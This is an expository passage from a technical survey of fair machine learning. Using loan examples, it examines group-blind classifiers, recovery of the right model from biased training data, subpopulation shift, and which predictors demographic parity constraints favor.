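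The proof confirms this reading. It divides the people outside the subgroup into at least $2n$ equally common types and assigns each type's outcome by a coin toss. A sample of $n$ people covers at most half of the types, and the algorithm can only guess the outcomes for the rest, so the expected error outside the subgroup is at least 1/4. The denominator is never more than 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4. The proof shows that error persists, which is the familiar no-free-lunch result, but it never compares the two groups' errors.

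The construction does support a weaker claim about disparity. Everyone in the subgroup has the same outcome, which is easy to learn. An algorithm that is wrong about at most 5% of the subgroup has a gap of at least 20 points on some of these tasks. Unless its predictions for the rest improve, it can close the gap only by making more mistakes in the subgroup. However, the subgroup is the better-served group here, and its size does not matter, so the construction doesn't support Than's explanation that small groups fare worse because samples contain few of their members. The book reviews are better evidence for that.

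Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially many samples, using a lower bound of $(1-p)c/4$ on the worst-case overall error and letting $c$ shrink slowly as the sample grows, for example like $1/\log n$. But the same construction gives a bound of $(1-p)/4$ whatever the value of $c$. With $p=0.2$, the worst-case error is at least 20% at every sample size, so no number of samples is enough, with or without fairness. The floor $c$ appears only in the definition of the ratio and does not constrain the algorithm, so the exponential figure does not result from fairness.

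### The cost of group-blind classifiers

The lender in the two-slope example needed to know each applicant's group to remove the disparity. Laws and contracts often prevent a lender from using the group when it makes a decision, even if its past records include it. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, measure how much accuracy is lost by satisfying a fairness constraint under that restriction. Their main case is equal opportunity with a tolerance $\alpha$, and they require the trained classifier to stay within the tolerance with high probability for any population.

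The best fair classifier approves an applicant if

$$2\eta-1>\lambda\varphi,$$

where $\eta$ is the probability of repayment given what the classifier may use, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $\varphi$ determines whose approvals the constraint raises or lowers. If the classifier can use the group, $\varphi$ is positive in one group and negative in the other, and Hou and Zhang show that $|\lambda|$ never exceeds 1. If it cannot, $\varphi$ depends on how strongly an applicant's features suggest one group or the other. For some populations, $|\lambda|$ then grows like $1/\alpha$.

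Suppose, for example, that the groups are equally large, 55% of group $a$'s repayers live in the north of a city and 45% in the south, and the shares are reversed for group $b$. A lender that knows the group can narrow the gap in true positive rates by one point by rejecting another 1% of group $a$'s repayers. A lender that knows only the neighborhood has to reject another 10% of northern repayers, because almost half of them belong to group $b$. The second lender therefore changes ten times as many decisions to narrow the gap by the same amount.

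The multiplier also magnifies estimation errors. Let $e_Y$ and $e_A$ be the errors in estimating the probabilities of repayment and of group membership, and let a larger $\gamma$ again mean fewer applicants near the cutoff. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess risk over the best fair classifier of the same type is at most

$$\text{group-aware: } \frac{|\lambda|}{\sqrt n}+e_Y^{\,1+\gamma},\qquad \text{group-blind: } \frac{|\lambda|}{\sqrt n}+\big(|\lambda|\,e_A\big)^{1+\gamma}+\big((1+|\lambda|)\,e_Y\big)^{1+\gamma}.$$

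With 10,000 borrowers and a tolerance of five points, $|\lambda|$ could be about 20 for a group-blind classifier, which makes the first term 0.2. For a group-aware classifier, the first term is at most 0.01. Hou and Zhang prove that for tolerances not much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, no algorithm with the same fairness guarantee can improve on the group-blind rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The best group-blind fair classifier is also often less accurate than the best group-aware one, and these bounds don't include that difference.

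In a simulation with five features, the lowest error possible for a group-blind classifier was 21.7% when the tolerance for disparity was 20 points and 26.3% when it was eight. Hou and Zhang's method, with 1,000 people for training and another 1,000 for adjusting the classifier, had errors of 25.3% and 31.2%. At the stricter tolerance, two competing methods had errors of about 27% and 28%, but in one run out of 20 their disparity was above 20 and 15 points respectively, compared with nine points for Hou and Zhang's. Hou and Zhang's method therefore has a higher error in exchange for a disparity that varies less between samples.

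The simulation used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of failure, even a group-aware lender would need about 57 million past repayers from each group to guarantee a tolerance of ten points.

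## Recovering the right model from biased training data

The accuracy comparisons so far have mostly treated the lender's records as correct, in which case a fairness constraint can improve accuracy only by reducing variance. When the records are biased, a constraint can also improve accuracy by ruling out the model that best fits them, if that model violates the constraint and the best model for the real population satisfies it. More data with the same bias would only reinforce the choice of the wrong model.

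Many studies of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy cannot detect this benefit. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out that researchers in these studies accept that past unfairness distorted the recorded outcomes, but still measure accuracy against them.

### An example with missing repayers

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 from group $a$ and 200 from group $b$. Half of each group are strong applicants, of whom 70% would repay, and half are weak applicants, of whom 30% would. High savings identify the strong applicants in group $a$, and a long time at the same address identifies them in group $b$, so the lender cannot apply group $a$'s rule to everyone. The most accurate rule approves the strong applicants in both groups.

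Now suppose the lender's records include all of group $b$'s defaulters but are missing 70% of its repayers, perhaps because a rival bank took over their loans. Group $b$'s 100 strong applicants include 70 repayers and 30 defaulters, but only 21 of the repayers are in the records. The recorded repayment rate for strong applicants is therefore 21 out of 51, or 41%, so ordinary training rejects them along with group $b$'s weak applicants.

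| Rule | Mistakes in the records | Mistakes in the population | True positive rate, group a | True positive rate, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 279 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| Approve strong applicants in group a only | 270 | 340 | 70% | 0% |
| Reject everyone | 430 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Approve everyone | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

The second rule fits the records best, but it violates equal opportunity. The first rule satisfies equal opportunity even in the biased records. Group $b$ has 100 repayers, of whom 70 are strong applicants. The records contain 30 of these repayers, and 21 of those are strong, which is still 70%. A lender that requires equal opportunity therefore rejects the second rule and chooses the first, without knowing that anyone is missing from the records.

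Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that a lender whose data has this kind of bias still gets the right fair set under equal opportunity, whatever its hypothesis class. The fair set depends on the distribution, but only through true positive rates. These depend only on the characteristics of repayers, and losing repayers at random does not change the mix of those characteristics.

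### Blum and Stangl's theorem

The example is a case of a theorem by Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that group $a$'s records are accurate and that three things can go wrong with group $b$'s:

- Each repayer stays in the records with probability $\beta_+$.
- Each defaulter stays in the records with probability $\beta_-$.
- Each repayer who stays is mislabeled as a defaulter with probability $\nu$.

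Blum and Stangl assume that these probabilities do not depend on an applicant's other features. They also assume that the best rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong about each applicant with the same probability $\eta$, which is below 1/2. These two assumptions about the rule imply that the groups have equal base rates. The rule can differ between groups.

Let $r$ be group $b$'s share of applicants. With unlimited data, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity in the biased records is the best rule for the real population if

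$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)\beta_+-\eta\beta_-\big]>0,$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta(1-2\nu)\beta_+\big]>0.$$

The first condition requires that recorded repayers outnumber recorded defaulters among everyone the best rule approves in the two groups combined. In the example, there are 301 repayers and 150 defaulters. The second condition requires that recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers among everyone the rule rejects, and the example has 350 defaulters and 129 repayers.

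The proof begins by showing that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity in the biased records. Blum and Stangl then take any other rule that satisfies it and remove offsetting mistakes, in which the rule approves some weak applicants and rejects some strong ones. This lowers the error in the records and leaves the true positive rates unchanged. The remaining rules are all too lenient or all too strict, to the same degree in both groups. Their error changes linearly as they become stricter or more lenient, so the lowest error must be at an endpoint. The endpoints are the best rule, rejecting everyone, and approving everyone, and the two conditions ensure that the best rule has the lowest error of the three.

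If group $b$ makes up at most a quarter of applicants and $\eta$ is below 1/3, the conditions hold however severe the bias is. The lender could recover the best rule even if its records listed nearly all of group $b$'s repayers as defaulters. This works because, under the constraint, a lender that rejects all of group $b$ must also reject all of group $a$, where the records are accurate and rejecting everyone would produce many mistakes.

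The theorem assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data a lender would need. They simulated data with three features, a minority of 20%, and a best rule with an error rate of 40%. They then deleted some of the minority's positive examples and fitted a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalized odds. The table shows how often the constrained model made the same decision as the best rule, averaged over all levels of deletion.

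| Training examples | Agreement with the best rule | Comparison with unconstrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often worse when few or a moderate number of positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or fewer were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only about 64% of the minority. A small lender with mildly biased records may therefore do better without the constraint, even if all the theorem's assumptions hold.

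### Other constraints and re-weighting

Other fairness criteria recover the best rule from fewer kinds of bias. A lender can also correct the data directly by giving group $b$'s recorded repayers extra weight until their weighted share of group $b$ matches the share of repayers in group $a$.

| Method | Repayers missing | Repayers mislabeled | Both, with defaulters missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
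| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |
| Re-weighting | Yes | Yes | No |

("Yes" means that recovery is possible under conditions like those above.)

When repayers are missing from the data, equalized odds works because the defaulters are unaffected, so false positive rates stay correct. But mislabeling adds repayers to the recorded defaulters. If the records listed 70% of group $b$'s repayers as defaulters, the best rule would appear to have a false positive rate of 46% in group $b$ and 30% in group $a$. Equalized odds would then exclude the best rule, while equal opportunity would still allow it.

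Demographic parity has the opposite problem. When repayers are missing, the best rule approves 50% of group $a$ but only 39% of group $b$'s recorded applicants, because strong applicants are more likely to be missing. To equalize the rates, the lender would approve all of group $b$'s strong applicants and 14 of its 79 recorded weak ones. In the real population, this rule approves 59% of group $b$ and makes 307 mistakes. The best rule makes 300 and ordinary training leads to 340, so a constraint can help even when it isn't exactly right.

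When repayers are only mislabeled, demographic parity recovers the best rule under the same condition as equal opportunity. Mislabeling leaves everyone in the records, so the best rule still approves half of each group, and the same comparison of endpoints gives the condition. Blum and Stangl incorrectly say that demographic parity fails in this case too. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule from missing data as well, but their proof wrongly assumes that approval rates are the same in the biased records as in the population. The example with missing repayers meets their conditions, and demographic parity still excludes the best rule.

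Re-weighting fails when two kinds of bias cancel out in a group's repayment rate. In a case that Blum and Stangl construct, group $b$ has 200 repayers and 600 defaulters, and the features predict repayment perfectly. Two-thirds of the defaulters are missing from the training data, and half of the repayers are mislabeled as defaulters. The data therefore contain 100 recorded repayers and 300 recorded defaulters. This matches the true repayment rate of 25%, so re-weighting changes nothing. But half of the people the lender should approve are recorded as defaulters, so approving them and rejecting them give the same training error. Requiring equal opportunity still recovers the best rule if group $a$ is large enough.

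In practice, mislabeling may do more damage than missing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that mislabeling affected fairness considerably more than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group did. Even when mislabeling was weak, models came closer to equal opportunity if they were trained without any examples from that group.

### Extensions of the theorem

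Sharma and Deshpande replace Blum and Stangl's case analysis with a more general argument. For each of several kinds of bias, the recorded probability of repayment is an increasing function of the true one, so sorting a group's applicants by recorded probability still puts them in the right order. The best fair rule sets a cutoff for each group, and recovering the right model only requires those cutoffs to fall in the gap between weak and strong applicants. Sharma and Deshpande use this to prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, which Blum and Stangl had noted.

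They then let the best rule's error rate vary between applicants, up to a maximum $\delta$ below 1/2. They assume that the best rule approves equal shares of both groups and that base rates are equal. They infer that it satisfies equal opportunity, but this doesn't follow. If the best rule approves half of each group and is wrong about 30% of one and 10% of the other, both groups repay at a rate of 50%, but the true positive rates are 70% and 90%. The extension must therefore separately assume that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity.

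Another extension lets lenders abstain on uncertain applicants. Sharma and Deshpande state that, for any distribution, equal opportunity recovers the right decisions about everyone else, but their proof assumes that no applicants fall in the uncertain range, the case abstention was meant to handle.

Their most general result covers any hypothesis class, including linear scores, but only when the bias is mild. It requires the best model in the class to be fair and *robust*, meaning it stays the best when the repayment probabilities change slightly, by an amount governed by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, repayers and defaulters must remain in the records at rates within 5% of each other, so the theorem would not cover a lender that lost 70% of group $b$'s repayers. If nobody is missing and group $b$ makes up 20% of applicants, the theorem still holds with up to 25% of the group's repayers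 mislabeled.

Finally, they apply the bias repeatedly, as might happen if each year's decisions distorted the next year's records. They conclude that recovery is impossible after enough rounds if each round also removes some defaulters. This is right in the limit, since no records from group $b$ would be left, but their bound on the number of rounds is too strict. With $\eta=0.3$, $r=0.2$ and half of the defaulters lost in each round, it rules out recovery after two rounds. Yet if the lender also loses half of the repayers each time, it still has an unbiased quarter of group $b$ and can easily recover the best rule from it. The practical difficulty is sample size. If 30% of group $b$'s repayers survive each round, about one in 400 is left after five rounds, and the lender can hardly estimate a true positive rate from so few.

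### When equal opportunity excludes the best rule

Recovery depends on the bias among repayers being unrelated to their features. Suppose the lender loses the records of 70% of group $b$'s 70 strong repayers but none of its 30 weak ones. That leaves 21 strong and 30 weak repayers in the data, so the best rule's true positive rate appears to be 41% instead of 70%, and equal opportunity excludes that rule.

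The same happens if base rates differ and the features predict repayment imperfectly. If only 20% of group $b$ were strong applicants, the best rule's true positive rate in that group would be 37%, because most of the group's repayers would be weak applicants. Akpinar and colleagues simulated different gaps in base rates, using 30,000 training examples and deleting 40% of the minority's positive examples. The constrained model matched the best rule only when base rates were equal.

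Mistakes in both directions also cause problems. If 30% of all outcomes in group $b$ are recorded wrongly, some of its recorded repayers are defaulters. The best rule's true positive rate then appears to be 58% in group $b$, and the lender may have to treat group $a$ worse to match it. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) demonstrated this on the Adult income data by reversing 30% of women's labels. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy for men, whose labels were clean, from 80.4% to 73.0%.

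### When the mix of groups changes

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, start from the bias instead of the criterion and ask which differences between the training data and the target population a constraint can correct. They assume that only the subgroups' shares differ, and that any given model's error within each subgroup is the same in both. For equalized odds, the subgroups are the repayers and defaulters in each group.

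List a model's errors in the subgroups as a vector $R$, and the subgroups' shares as $\tilde P$ in the training data and $P^*$ in the target population. The model's overall error is then the inner product of its errors and the shares. Let $R^*$ be the errors of the best model for the target population, and suppose that this model is fair. If randomized models are allowed, constrained training recovers it if and only if

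$$\tilde P = Q + v,$$

where $R^*$ is also the best without any constraint when the shares are replaced by the weights $Q$, and $v$ is orthogonal to the errors of every fair model. (This is a simplified form of their condition.) The vector $v$ is the part of the bias that the constraint removes. It adds nothing to the error of any fair model, so the training data rank fair models exactly as $Q$ would, and $R^*$ comes first. There is no limit on how large $v$ can be. The constraint gives no protection against the rest of the bias, the difference between $Q$ and $P^*$, which is harmless only if the best model stays the best in spite of it.

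What counts as $v$ depends on the fairness criterion. If fairness means equal error rates in both groups, any change in the groups' shares qualifies, because the shares always add up to one. With equalized odds, the mix of groups may change among repayers and among defaulters, but the overall share of repayers must stay the same. In the example with missing repayers, that share falls from 50% to 46%, so the change does not qualify. The lender still recovers the best rule, because strong applicants remain worth approving even when repayers count slightly less.

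Maity and colleagues also describe two ways in which a constraint can harm the target population. One occurs when the best model for that population is not fair. Suppose an unconstrained model has an error rate of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, and the best model with equal error rates has 18% on each. The fair model has the lower overall error only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the target population. If the majority makes up 90% of the training data but 75% of the target population, the minority is underrepresented in the training data, but requiring equal error rates still raises the overall error on the target population from 15% to 18%.

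Training with a fairness constraint can miss the best model even when that model is fair, because it may choose a different fair model. If group $b$ made up 90% of applicants in the example with missing repayers, Blum and Stangl's first condition would fail. Ordinary training would approve only group $a$'s strong applicants and misclassify 48% of the population. Training with equal opportunity would reject everyone and misclassify 50%, although the best rule also satisfies the constraint and misclassifies only 30%.

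To test the theory on real data, Maity and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS records, with four groups defined by race and gender. They evaluated the models on data with the original mix of groups and on data with equal numbers from each group.

| Training | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tight equalized odds | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Loose equalized odds | 66.8% | 63.4% |

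The tighter constraint slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training data but raised it by 1.8 points on the balanced population. Both tests treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so they support the theory for changes in the mix of groups but not for mislabeled outcomes.

### Can a lender check that the best rule is fair?

All these recovery results assume that the best model for the real population satisfies the constraint, and a lender generally can't verify this from biased records. In the example, the records show that 50% of group $a$ and 23% of group $b$ repaid. The lender would see the same records if nobody were missing and 23% of group $b$ really repaid. In that case the best rule would reject all of group $b$, and equal opportunity would make the lender's decisions less accurate. More records of the same kind would not help the lender tell the two situations apart.

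Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that any records are compatible with equal base rates if people may be missing at rates that depend on their group and outcome. Mislabeling is easier to rule out. In one of their examples, the records show a positive outcome for all men with doctorates and for no men with only a bachelor's degree. Random mislabeling would have produced some exceptions, so the men's recorded rate of 71% must be nearly correct. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a positive outcome, so at most a third of women's positive outcomes can have been recorded as negative. The women's recorded rate is 27%, so their true rate is at most 41%, and mislabeling alone cannot reconcile the data with equal base rates. Records that pass such a test show only that the assumption of equal base rates is possible.

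Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there is always an ideal distribution for which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) similarly replaces training under a fairness constraint with ordinary training on an altered distribution. A constraint can thus be read as a claim that the altered distribution is the real one, but the existence of such a distribution is not evidence for that claim.

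The evidence has to come from outside the records, such as from a second measure of the outcome. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at about the same rate but are arrested for at very different rates. Favier and colleagues cite an American health-care algorithm that used patients' costs to measure their needs. Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score, which showed that costs understated Black patients' needs.

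*ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models trained on the biased labels were less accurate when tested on those labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. Methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a lender that picks a method by its accuracy on biased records may pick the wrong one.

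A lender can also collect new data, a remedy that Dutta and colleagues analyze. It could approve 100 randomly chosen strong applicants from group $b$ and see how many repay. About 70 should repay if repayers were missing from its records, compared with about 41 if the records were accurate. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the result would be clear. A hundred loans are far too few to train a model with many features, but enough to test an assumption that improves a model trained on thousands of biased records.

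Evidence about how the bias arose is also useful. The experiment with fictitious résumés showed that employers treated equally qualified applicants differently, which suggests that past hiring decisions are biased labels, but it did not show that the groups were equally qualified on average. A lender that knows well how the bias arose may not need a fairness constraint at all. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has the user describe how the bias changes features or outcomes, then trains a model to predict the unbiased outcomes. This can handle biases that equal opportunity cannot, such as mistakes in both directions, but the user has to describe them correctly.

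Good evidence of equal base rates does not show that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity, because the features may predict repayment better in one group than in the other, as in the case of the 70% and 90% true positive rates. The lender should therefore make some of its test loans to weak applicants, since its rule's true positive rate also depends on how many of them would repay.

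## Which predictors parity constraints and unconstrained learning favor

A fairness constraint rarely determines which model a lender gets, because many models usually satisfy it. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to group $a$, of whom 50% would repay, and 40% belong to group $b$, of whom 20% would repay. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups, but that rate could be 20%, 50% or anything else. Training picks the model that satisfies the constraint with the lowest error, which tends to favor the larger group.

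The fair set can be large even when the model cannot use group membership. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, construct a different fair score from every continuous nondecreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. A small class, however, may contain almost no fair scores. If both groups' features are normally distributed with different means, and one group's variance is twice the other's, the only linear scores with the same distribution in both groups are constants.

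### The pull toward the majority

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove a theorem about which fair model has the lowest error. They make four assumptions:

- The lender minimizes its share of wrong decisions.
- It can use any rule based on the features and the group, including randomized rules.
- The features and the group together determine the outcome exactly.
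- One group makes up a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the population, with $\delta>0$.

They measure disparity by adding up, over all outcomes $y$ and groups $g$, the differences between each group's predictions and the overall predictions:

$$\phi(f)=\sum_{y}\sum_{g}\big|P(\hat Y=y\mid A=g)-P(\hat Y=y)\big|.$$

If the lender requires $\phi(f)\le\alpha$, the best rule satisfies, for every group $g$,

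$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\hat Y\mid A=g),\,P(Y\mid A=\text{majority})\big)\le\Big(\frac12+\frac1{4\delta}\Big)\alpha.$$

TV is the total variation distance. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the difference between the group's approval rate and the majority's repayment rate. With exact parity, $\alpha$ is zero, so the lender in the example approves 50% of each group.

| Approval rate in both groups | Errors in group a | Errors in group b | Overall error |
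|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| 38% | 12% | 18% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 12% |

Lowering the common approval rate by one point from 50% adds 0.6 points of error in group $a$ and removes only 0.4 points in group $b$, so the lender keeps the rate at 50%. At that rate, it makes no mistakes about group $a$. In group $b$, it approves everyone who would repay and three-eighths of those who would default.

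The best common rate is a weighted median of the groups' repayment rates. If group $a$'s share fell from just above half to just below, the best rate would drop abruptly from 50% to 20%. When no group's share exceeds half, the best rate may not be the largest group's repayment rate. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and repayment rates of 50%, 30% and 20%, the lender would approve 30% of each group, which is the repayment rate of the second-largest group.

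With a tolerance of 0.02 and $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the deviation is $3\times0.02=0.06$, so both approval rates lie between 44% and 56%. The true deviation is smaller. With two groups, $\phi$ is twice the difference in approval rates, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows a difference of one point, and the best rule approves 50% of group $a$ and 49% of group $b$. The bound is especially loose when the majority is slim. With a majority of 51%, the bound is 0.51, but the best rule still stays within one point of the majority's repayment rate.

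### Mutual information and maximal correlation

Some fair learning methods limit other measures of dependence between decisions and groups. Mutual information measures how much a decision reveals about the group. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables, and for yes-or-no decisions about two groups it is the size of the ordinary correlation. For these measures, Lei and colleagues bound only the *average* deviation over the population, so a small group could deviate more. The bounds are

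$$\Big(\frac12+\frac1{4\delta}\Big)\sqrt{2\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\frac12+\frac1{4\delta}\Big)\max\{r\alpha,\sqrt{r\alpha}\},$$

for mutual information (with natural logarithms) and maximal correlation respectively. Here $r$ is one less than the number of groups or the number of outcomes, whichever is smaller.

In the example, a mutual information of at most 0.02 gives a bound of 0.6, which is useless because no approval rate can differ from 50% by more than 0.5. One reason is that a tolerance of 0.02 is much looser than it looks, since it allows the approval rates to differ by about 20 points. The best rule approves 50% of group $a$ and 30% of group $b$, so the majority still keeps its own rate and the minority moves only as far as the constraint requires.

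For maximal correlation, the bound at 0.02 is 0.42. The squared deviations are proportional to the square of the correlation, so a sharper argument would remove the square root and lower the bound to 0.06.

### Uncertain outcomes

Lenders can rarely predict repayment perfectly, so the third assumption matters. Lei and colleagues extend the theorem to uncertain outcomes if the lender tries to match its approval probabilities to the repayment probabilities. They assume that observing a given set of features multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that is the same in every group.

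This assumption is very restrictive when outcomes are yes-or-no and repayment rates differ. Suppose high savings raise the chance of repayment by a fifth in both groups, from 50% to 60% in group $a$ and from 20% to 24% in group $b$. The chance of default then falls by a fifth in group $a$, from 50% to 40%, but only by a twentieth in group $b$, from 80% to 76%. The assumption fails because the factors for default differ. It can hold only if the features do not help the lender predict who within a group will repay. Another version of the theorem allows departures from the assumption that average no more than half the tolerance.

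When features are useful and outcomes are uncertain, parity changes the favored predictor more gradually. Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate classifier under parity moves each group's cutoff away from 50% by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. The table shows the earlier two-cutoff example with different group sizes. In that example, an unconstrained lender approves 62.5% of the first group and 37.5% of the second.

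| First group's share of applicants | Cutoffs | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% and 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% and 38% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 54% and 34% | 57.5% |

The common rate here is the average of the two original rates, weighted by group size, so a 60% majority has more influence than the minority but no longer determines the result alone.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

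Lei and colleagues note that their results do not apply to equalized odds. If the features and the group determine the outcome, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the constraint does not shift it toward either group. In the example, the perfect predictor approves 50% of group $a$ and 20% of group $b$.

For equal opportunity with uncertain outcomes, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive cutoffs that depend on each group's number of repayers rather than its number of members. In the example, group $a$'s repayers make up 30% of all applicants and group $b$'s make up 8%. If the constraint requires raising group $a$'s cutoff from 50% to 56%, it lowers group $b$'s to 36%. The cutoffs of two equally large groups can therefore move by different amounts if one group repays more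 often.

### How the choice of loss changes the result

Lei and colleagues' theorem applies to a loss that counts mistakes, and they leave other losses for future work. Feng and colleagues identify the best predictor for several losses when scores must have the same distribution in both groups. With cross-entropy, as with squared loss, the score at each rank is the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. If the lender knows only each applicant's group, it predicts a 38% chance of repayment for everyone. With absolute loss, the average is replaced by a median. If a lender predicts profits with little noise, that median is close to the majority's value, and with more noise it moves toward the size-weighted average.

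The measure of disparity also matters when the lender allows some disparity to remain. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, compare people at the same rank in two groups and limit the gaps between their scores. Under squared loss, the average of the two groups' scores at each rank, weighted by group size, stays fixed. With a 60–40 split, the larger group's scores therefore move by 40% of any reduction in the gap and the smaller group's by 60%.

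Suppose the gap is 10 points at half of the ranks and 30 points at the other half, and the tolerance is 10 points.

| What the lender limits | Remaining gap where it was 10 | Remaining gap where it was 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 20 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Largest gap | 10 | 10 |

Limiting the average gap eliminates small gaps but leaves large ones, while limiting the largest gap leaves small ones unchanged. The same tolerance can therefore protect different people depending on whether it applies to the average gap or the largest one.

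### A robust-optimization remedy

To weaken the pull toward the majority, Lei and colleagues train against the least favorable mix of groups instead of the actual one. If $R_g(f)$ is the error in group $g$, their method solves

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \Big[\sum_g q_g R_g(f)+\lambda\,\phi(f)\Big],$$

where the weights $q$ must stay within a chosen distance of the groups' true shares. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the model to lower the objective and the weights to raise it.

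Suppose the weight on group $a$ may lie anywhere between 40% and 80% and the lender requires exact parity. If it approves 50% of each group, all its mistakes are in group $b$, and its worst-case error is 18%. If it approves 35%, halfway between the groups' repayment rates, the error is 15% in both groups and therefore 15% under any weights. The robust lender therefore approves 35% of each group, which raises its error in the actual population from 12% to 15%.

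Lei and colleagues tested this on COMPAS and Adult samples that they set to be 80% majority group. The majority is non-white defendants in COMPAS and men in Adult. The table shows results for neural networks. A negative prediction means no reoffending in COMPAS and a low income in Adult.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Negative predictions, majority | Negative predictions, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
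| COMPAS, ordinary | 68.0% | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 66.8% | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, robust parity | 66.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Adult, ordinary | 85.1% | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 83.2% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Adult, robust parity | 82.5% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

The parity penalty left the majority's rates almost unchanged and moved the minority's most of the way toward them. White defendants became about twice as likely to be predicted to reoffend. In the Adult data, women became about three times as likely to be predicted to have a high income, so moving toward the majority's rates does not always mean worse outcomes for the minority. The robust method brought both groups close to the midpoints of the original rates, 60% and 83%, and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

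These outcomes are uncertain, so the theorem's main assumption does not hold. If each group influenced the predictor in proportion to its size, the negative rates would be about 52% in COMPAS and 78% in Adult. The actual results are clearly closer to the majority's rate than this in COMPAS, but only slightly closer in Adult.

In one test, a network predicted gender from celebrity photographs, and the groups were blond people (80%) and everyone else. Training with a mutual-information penalty raised the share of non-blond people it classified as female from 57.3% to 98.8%, but hardly changed its overall accuracy.

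The pull can also discourage cooperation in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Lei and colleagues divided Adult data among four simulated organizations, one with 80% women and three with 20%. The first organization's accuracy was 74.8% with the shared parity model but 79.0% with a parity model trained only on its own data. The robust shared model raised its accuracy to 79.3% and lowered the others' by only 0.3 points.

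### What unconstrained learning favors

Training without a fairness constraint also favors some fairness criteria over others. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a score with nearly the lowest possible risk is nearly calibrated within groups. They define the calibration gap as the average difference between a score and the actual repayment rate of people in the same group with that score. For squared loss,

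$$\mathbb{E}\big|f-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f,A]\big|\le 4\sqrt{R(f)-R(f_B)},$$

where $f_B$ is the true probability of repayment given the features and the group. They prove a similar bound for logistic loss.

The Bayes model $f_B$ is calibrated, and under squared loss a score's excess risk is its average squared distance from $f_B$, so a score close to $f_B$ cannot be far from calibrated. This argument gives the bound without the factor of 4, so an excess risk of 0.0025 limits the calibration gap to five percentage points. With $n$ borrowers, the gap for a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population is of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$ in the worst case, so it can be ten times as large for a group of 1% as for the whole population.

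A score close to $f_B$ is generally far from demographic parity, because its average in each group is close to that group's repayment rate. For equalized odds, Liu and colleagues compare the average scores of people with the same outcome. Let $Q$ be the average distance between a group's repayment rate and the overall rate, and let $C$ be the share of the variance in repayment that the features and the group leave unexplained. For squared loss, the average difference between a group's score and the overall score among people with the same outcome is at least

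$$C\,Q-2\sqrt{R(f)-R(f_B)}.$$

In the example, $Q=0.6\times0.12+0.4\times0.18=0.144$. If the lender knows only the group, $C$ is 0.91, and the best score violates equalized odds by 13 points on average. If the lender can predict repayment perfectly, $C$ is zero and equalized odds holds, but the groups' average scores still differ by 30 points.

These results require enough data, a rich hypothesis class and features that reveal the group when group membership matters for prediction. If a lender in the example can neither see nor infer the group, it predicts 38% for everyone. This prediction satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but the calibration gap is 14.4 points.

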